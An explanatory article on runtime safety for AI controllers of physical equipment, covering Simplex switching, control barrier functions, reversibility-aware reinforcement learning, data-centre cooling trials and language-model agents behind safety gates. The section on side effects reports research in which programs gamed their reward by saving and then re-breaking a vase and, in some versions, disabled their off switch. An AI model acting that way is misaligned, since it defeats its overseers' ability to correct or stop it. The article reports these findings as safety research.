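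It is difficult to know when to switch to the safety controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes between admissible states, in which the equipment is within every limit, and recoverable states, in which the safety controller can keep it within those limits from then on. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the brakes can't stop the car in time.

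*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test in which the decision module calculates what would happen if the advanced controller acted for one more interval and the safety controller then took over permanently. If the equipment would stay within its limits, the advanced controller may act.

Suppose a server hall has a limit of 27 °C and can warm by at most 0.5 °C a minute, and the fallback needs three minutes to stop a rise. The hall may warm by another 1.5 °C after the fallback starts, so it has to start by 25.5 °C. If the decision module checks once a minute, the hall can warm by 0.5 °C between checks, so the module should switch to the fallback at 25 °C. Switching at 26 °C would be too late, even though the hall would still be 1 °C below its limit.

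The decision module can return control once the equipment is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains. In the server hall, it should wait until the temperature is well below 25 °C, or control could keep switching between the two controllers every few minutes.

Simplex has long been used in practice, and *S3A* (2012) lists pacemakers, advanced aircraft electronics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars among its uses. Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, has a similar design. Its fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

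The guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module both work. An untested backup fan is as dangerous as an untested backup in software. Verifying the safety controller in advance can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

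Engineers can certify only the states they can prove recoverable. If they prove too few, the fallback takes over when it isn't needed. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues reduce this problem for mobile robots by switching between several fallback controllers to suit the situation (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when a learned controller was driving.

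### Slowing down near the limit

A Simplex switch takes all control away from the agent at once. A control barrier function instead restricts each move, and restricts it more as the equipment approaches a limit. The function, *h*, measures the safety margin. For the server hall, *h* is 27 °C minus the present temperature, so it is positive inside the limit and negative beyond it. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the rule for equipment controlled in steps:

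*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now), where γ is above 0 and at most 1

Each step may use up at most a share γ of the remaining margin. If the hall is at 24 °C, *h* is 3. With γ at 0.2, the next *h* must be at least 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the next reading may be at most 24.6 °C, and the one after that at most 25.08 °C. The permitted rise keeps shrinking, and the hall never passes 27 °C, because multiplying a positive margin by 0.8 can't make it negative.

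| γ | Highest next reading | Highest after five steps | Highest after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24.15 °C | 24.68 °C | 25.20 °C |
| 0.2 | 24.60 °C | 26.02 °C | 26.68 °C |
| 1 | 27.00 °C | 27.00 °C | 27.00 °C |

A small γ makes the rule intervene early, while γ = 1 lets the agent go straight to the limit.

A program called a safety filter applies the rule by changing the agent's command as little as possible. Suppose a model of the hall predicts that each 1% cut in fan speed warms the hall by 0.04 °C before the next reading. The hall is at 24 °C, and the agent commands a 30% cut, which would bring it to 25.2 °C. The filter reduces the cut to 15%, which would bring the hall to 24.6 °C.

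This works only if, in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies the rule. On a very hot day, the hall may warm too quickly even with every fan at full speed. Limits can also conflict even when the agent could satisfy each one alone. For example, the temperature rule might require full cooling while a limit on electrical power forbids it.

### Wrong models and slow sensors

The filter relies on a prediction, so the guarantee weakens when the model of the plant is wrong. Suppose the hall gains 0.3 °C more at every step than the model predicts, perhaps because somebody has added servers, and the agent always uses its full allowance. Starting from 24 °C, the hall passes 27 °C on the fifth step and eventually settles at 28.5 °C, even though every command passed the check.

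Engineers can allow for an error if they know how large it can be. Adding 0.3 °C to the margin that the rule requires would limit the predicted temperature to 24.3 °C at the first step, which would keep the actual temperature at or below 24.6 °C.

Delay causes a different mistake. If the hall is warming by 0.4 °C a minute and its readings are two minutes old, a reading of 26.5 °C means the hall is already at 27.3 °C. Commands can also be slow to take effect. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) predict what state the system will be in when a command takes effect and apply the rule to that state. They add a margin for prediction errors, which is largest near the limit. They tested this in a simulation of a car's cruise control.

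In a power grid, the likely errors may be impossible to remove. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) designed filters to keep the grid's frequency within limits. The filters run on inverters, the devices that connect equipment such as solar panels and batteries to the grid. An ideal filter would need a central computer and a model of the system, which they consider impractical, so each of their filters uses only local estimates of the frequency and how fast it is changing. They calculated how far the frequency could go past its limits because of estimation errors, changing demand and the filter's own delay. The design worked in a detailed simulation of a standard test grid. This is a weaker guarantee than keeping the frequency within its limits, but engineers can allow for the calculated overshoot by setting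 tighter limits.

### Learning to keep a way back

Simplex and barrier functions need people to supply a trusted controller or a model. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Researchers in this field have tried to make the program learn which of its actions it can undo.

A robot learning a task by trial and error normally needs somebody to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) have the robot learn two skills together, one to do the task and one to restore the starting position. Before each action, the reset skill estimates how well it could recover afterwards. In the simplest case, this estimate is the probability that a reset would succeed. If the estimate is too low, the program aborts the attempt and starts the reset. A person steps in only when the reset has failed.

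All the tests used simulations. On a puck-pushing task, the robot learned somewhat more slowly than with a manual reset after every attempt, but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and also ended with a higher reward. In a small grid world, raising the threshold for aborting from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

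The method is hard to use on a live plant because, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, the program can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. It also treats every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach. And a real robot has to judge from noisy sensors whether it has restored the starting position.

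Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) also warn, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, that a program that tries to keep its starting state reachable may resist changes that people make. In their example, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can undo it, so the program has a reason to take the sushi away first.

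Their alternative, relative reachability, penalises the program for losing access to states that would otherwise have been within reach:

Penalty = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

*R* measures how easily the program can get from one state to another. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the program can get there and 0 if it can't. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the program had done nothing instead of its last action. Suppose the program could reach ten states from the baseline. If it pushes a box along a wall and can still reach nine of them, the penalty is 0.1. If it pushes the box into a corner and can reach only four, the penalty is 0.6. A measure based only on whether the program could return exactly to the baseline would give a penalty of 1 in both cases.

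The choice of baseline matters too. When Krakovna and colleagues used the state that would have resulted if the program had never acted, some versions took a vase off a conveyor belt, collected the reward for saving it, and then put it back to be smashed. With the better baseline, relative reachability led to nearly ideal behaviour in the three small grid worlds built to test for these problems. In a fourth test, some versions that used the never-acted baseline and penalised only losses of access disabled the program's off switch.

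In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised the measure to attainable utility, which is how well the program could still pursue each of a range of goals. Calculating relative reachability exactly is still impractical for a real plant because it requires comparing every pair of states. A plant with 50 measurements has 10⁵⁰ possible states even if each measurement can take only ten values. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relied on limits written by engineers when it put learned controllers in charge of real cooling equipment.

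### Cooling Google's data centres

DeepMind and Google began in 2016 with a program that recommended cooling settings, but operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work. By August 2018, a new version was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

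1. The program collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how possible combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program discards actions in which it has little confidence and those that break the operators' limits. It chooses the action that should use the least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

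If the program breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state. The handover is gradual because a sudden change could itself cause trouble. Operators can also take over at any time, and the cooling then runs on the conventional rules.

These layers resemble Simplex, except that the failover responds after a limit is exceeded, while a Simplex monitor switches beforehand. The limits therefore have to be well within what the equipment can tolerate. Google restricted the program to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result.

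The company reported that the energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao don't say how often the failover operated.

A later trial, reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), had a better comparison. The researchers worked with the equipment company Trane to test a similar program for three months at each of two sites. They couldn't split one cooling plant into a canary and a control group, so they ran the program and Trane's conventional rules on alternate days. They ignored the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The program cut energy use by 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

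The program had to respect 59 limits on its actions, which it could guarantee, and 24 limits on the resulting measurements, which it could only predict. Ten neural networks predicted each measurement, and the program added one standard deviation of their predictions as a safety margin. For example, if a water temperature had a limit of 45 °F and the networks predicted 44 °F with a standard deviation of 1.5 °F, the program would reject the action. Measurements stayed within their limits about as often as under the conventional rules.

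The trial also ran into most of the problems that make physical control difficult:

- Wrong models. The early networks ignored the program's actions entirely. The old rules had rarely varied their settings, so a network could predict energy use quite well from the other measurements alone. Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal this. Engineers found it by changing one action at a time, such as the number of chillers, and checking whether the prediction moved as it should.
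- Drifting sensors. The sensor in one chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared pipe. The program learned to ask for 47 °F in order to get 45 °F. This saved energy, but if somebody had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same request would have produced water that was too warm.
- Wear. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off required confidence that the others could cope for that long. The researchers gave this decision to hand-written rules.
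- Conflicting limits. Sometimes the limits together ruled out every action. The program then handed control back to the conventional rules, and engineers worked out which limits to relax.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes AI control of data-centre cooling as increasingly common, with reported savings above 10%. It warns that the figures aren't always comparable and may not predict what another operator will save. The industry still cites a cut of up to 40% that Google reported in 2016.

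*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the Trane trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, and it doesn't accept Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. The doubt about Google's system seems too strong, because Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, describe their learning method as similar to the one in Google's data centres. For safety, the limits and the fallback matter more than the label, since they would work the same way with any controller.

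### Language models in control of equipment

Language models have a much shorter record with physical equipment. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning published up to March 2026. Only four reached the pilot stage, none reported sustained operation, and the reviewers judged none ready for industry to adopt now. One system in the review chose temperature settings in a real office using heat maps, sensor readings and the occupants' comments. The reviewers recommend using language models mainly to help operators find and interpret information, and conventional methods for fast control.

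Much of the other work uses simulations. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026), agents running GPT-5.6 Luna managed a simulated wheat field for 241 days. They chose when to water and fertilise it, neither of which can be undone. One agent proposed an action, another reviewed the amount, and an ordinary program checked it against fixed limits. In familiar weather, the agents did about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and they did better than it after a change of climate and soil. The reviewing agent could raise or lower the amount but couldn't cancel the action, even though cancelling is often the safest correction to an irreversible step.

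*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) proposes a more cautious arrangement for a chemical plant. A conventional controller would run the plant by default, and a language model would step in only when conditions moved away from those the controller was designed for. Every proposal from the model would have to pass a safety gate. The researchers have not yet tested this combination, and their experiments so far used a simulated distillation column.

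The most detailed live test comes from South Korea. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change settings on a real plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Several research groups use the plant every day. Each command goes through a safety layer that works like a small actuation gateway. It asks:

1. May the agent change this setting in this run?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
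3. Has a person changed something on the plant recently?
4. Is the step small enough, has the agent waited long enough since the last one, and are the hourly and total changes within their limits?

If the command passes, the layer writes the value, reads it back to confirm it, and keeps a record. It records refused commands too.

The agents brought the measurement they were controlling into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%.

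In a separate test on the plant's past records, Joo and Kim gave agents a detailed description of the equipment, including its known sensor faults. With this description, the agents avoided the most tempting misreading of each situation about 20 percentage points more often. They also used lessons from past incidents when the prompt included them, but seldom when they had to search the operating journal for them. An agent that controls equipment should therefore have the known faults in its prompt before it acts.

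The safety layer limits what the agent may request, but it doesn't predict how a permitted setting will affect the air. That setting could still be wrong on an unusually humid day or after a fan has failed. To catch such errors, the plant would also need a monitor that measures air conditions directly and switches control to a fallback while there is still time to recover.
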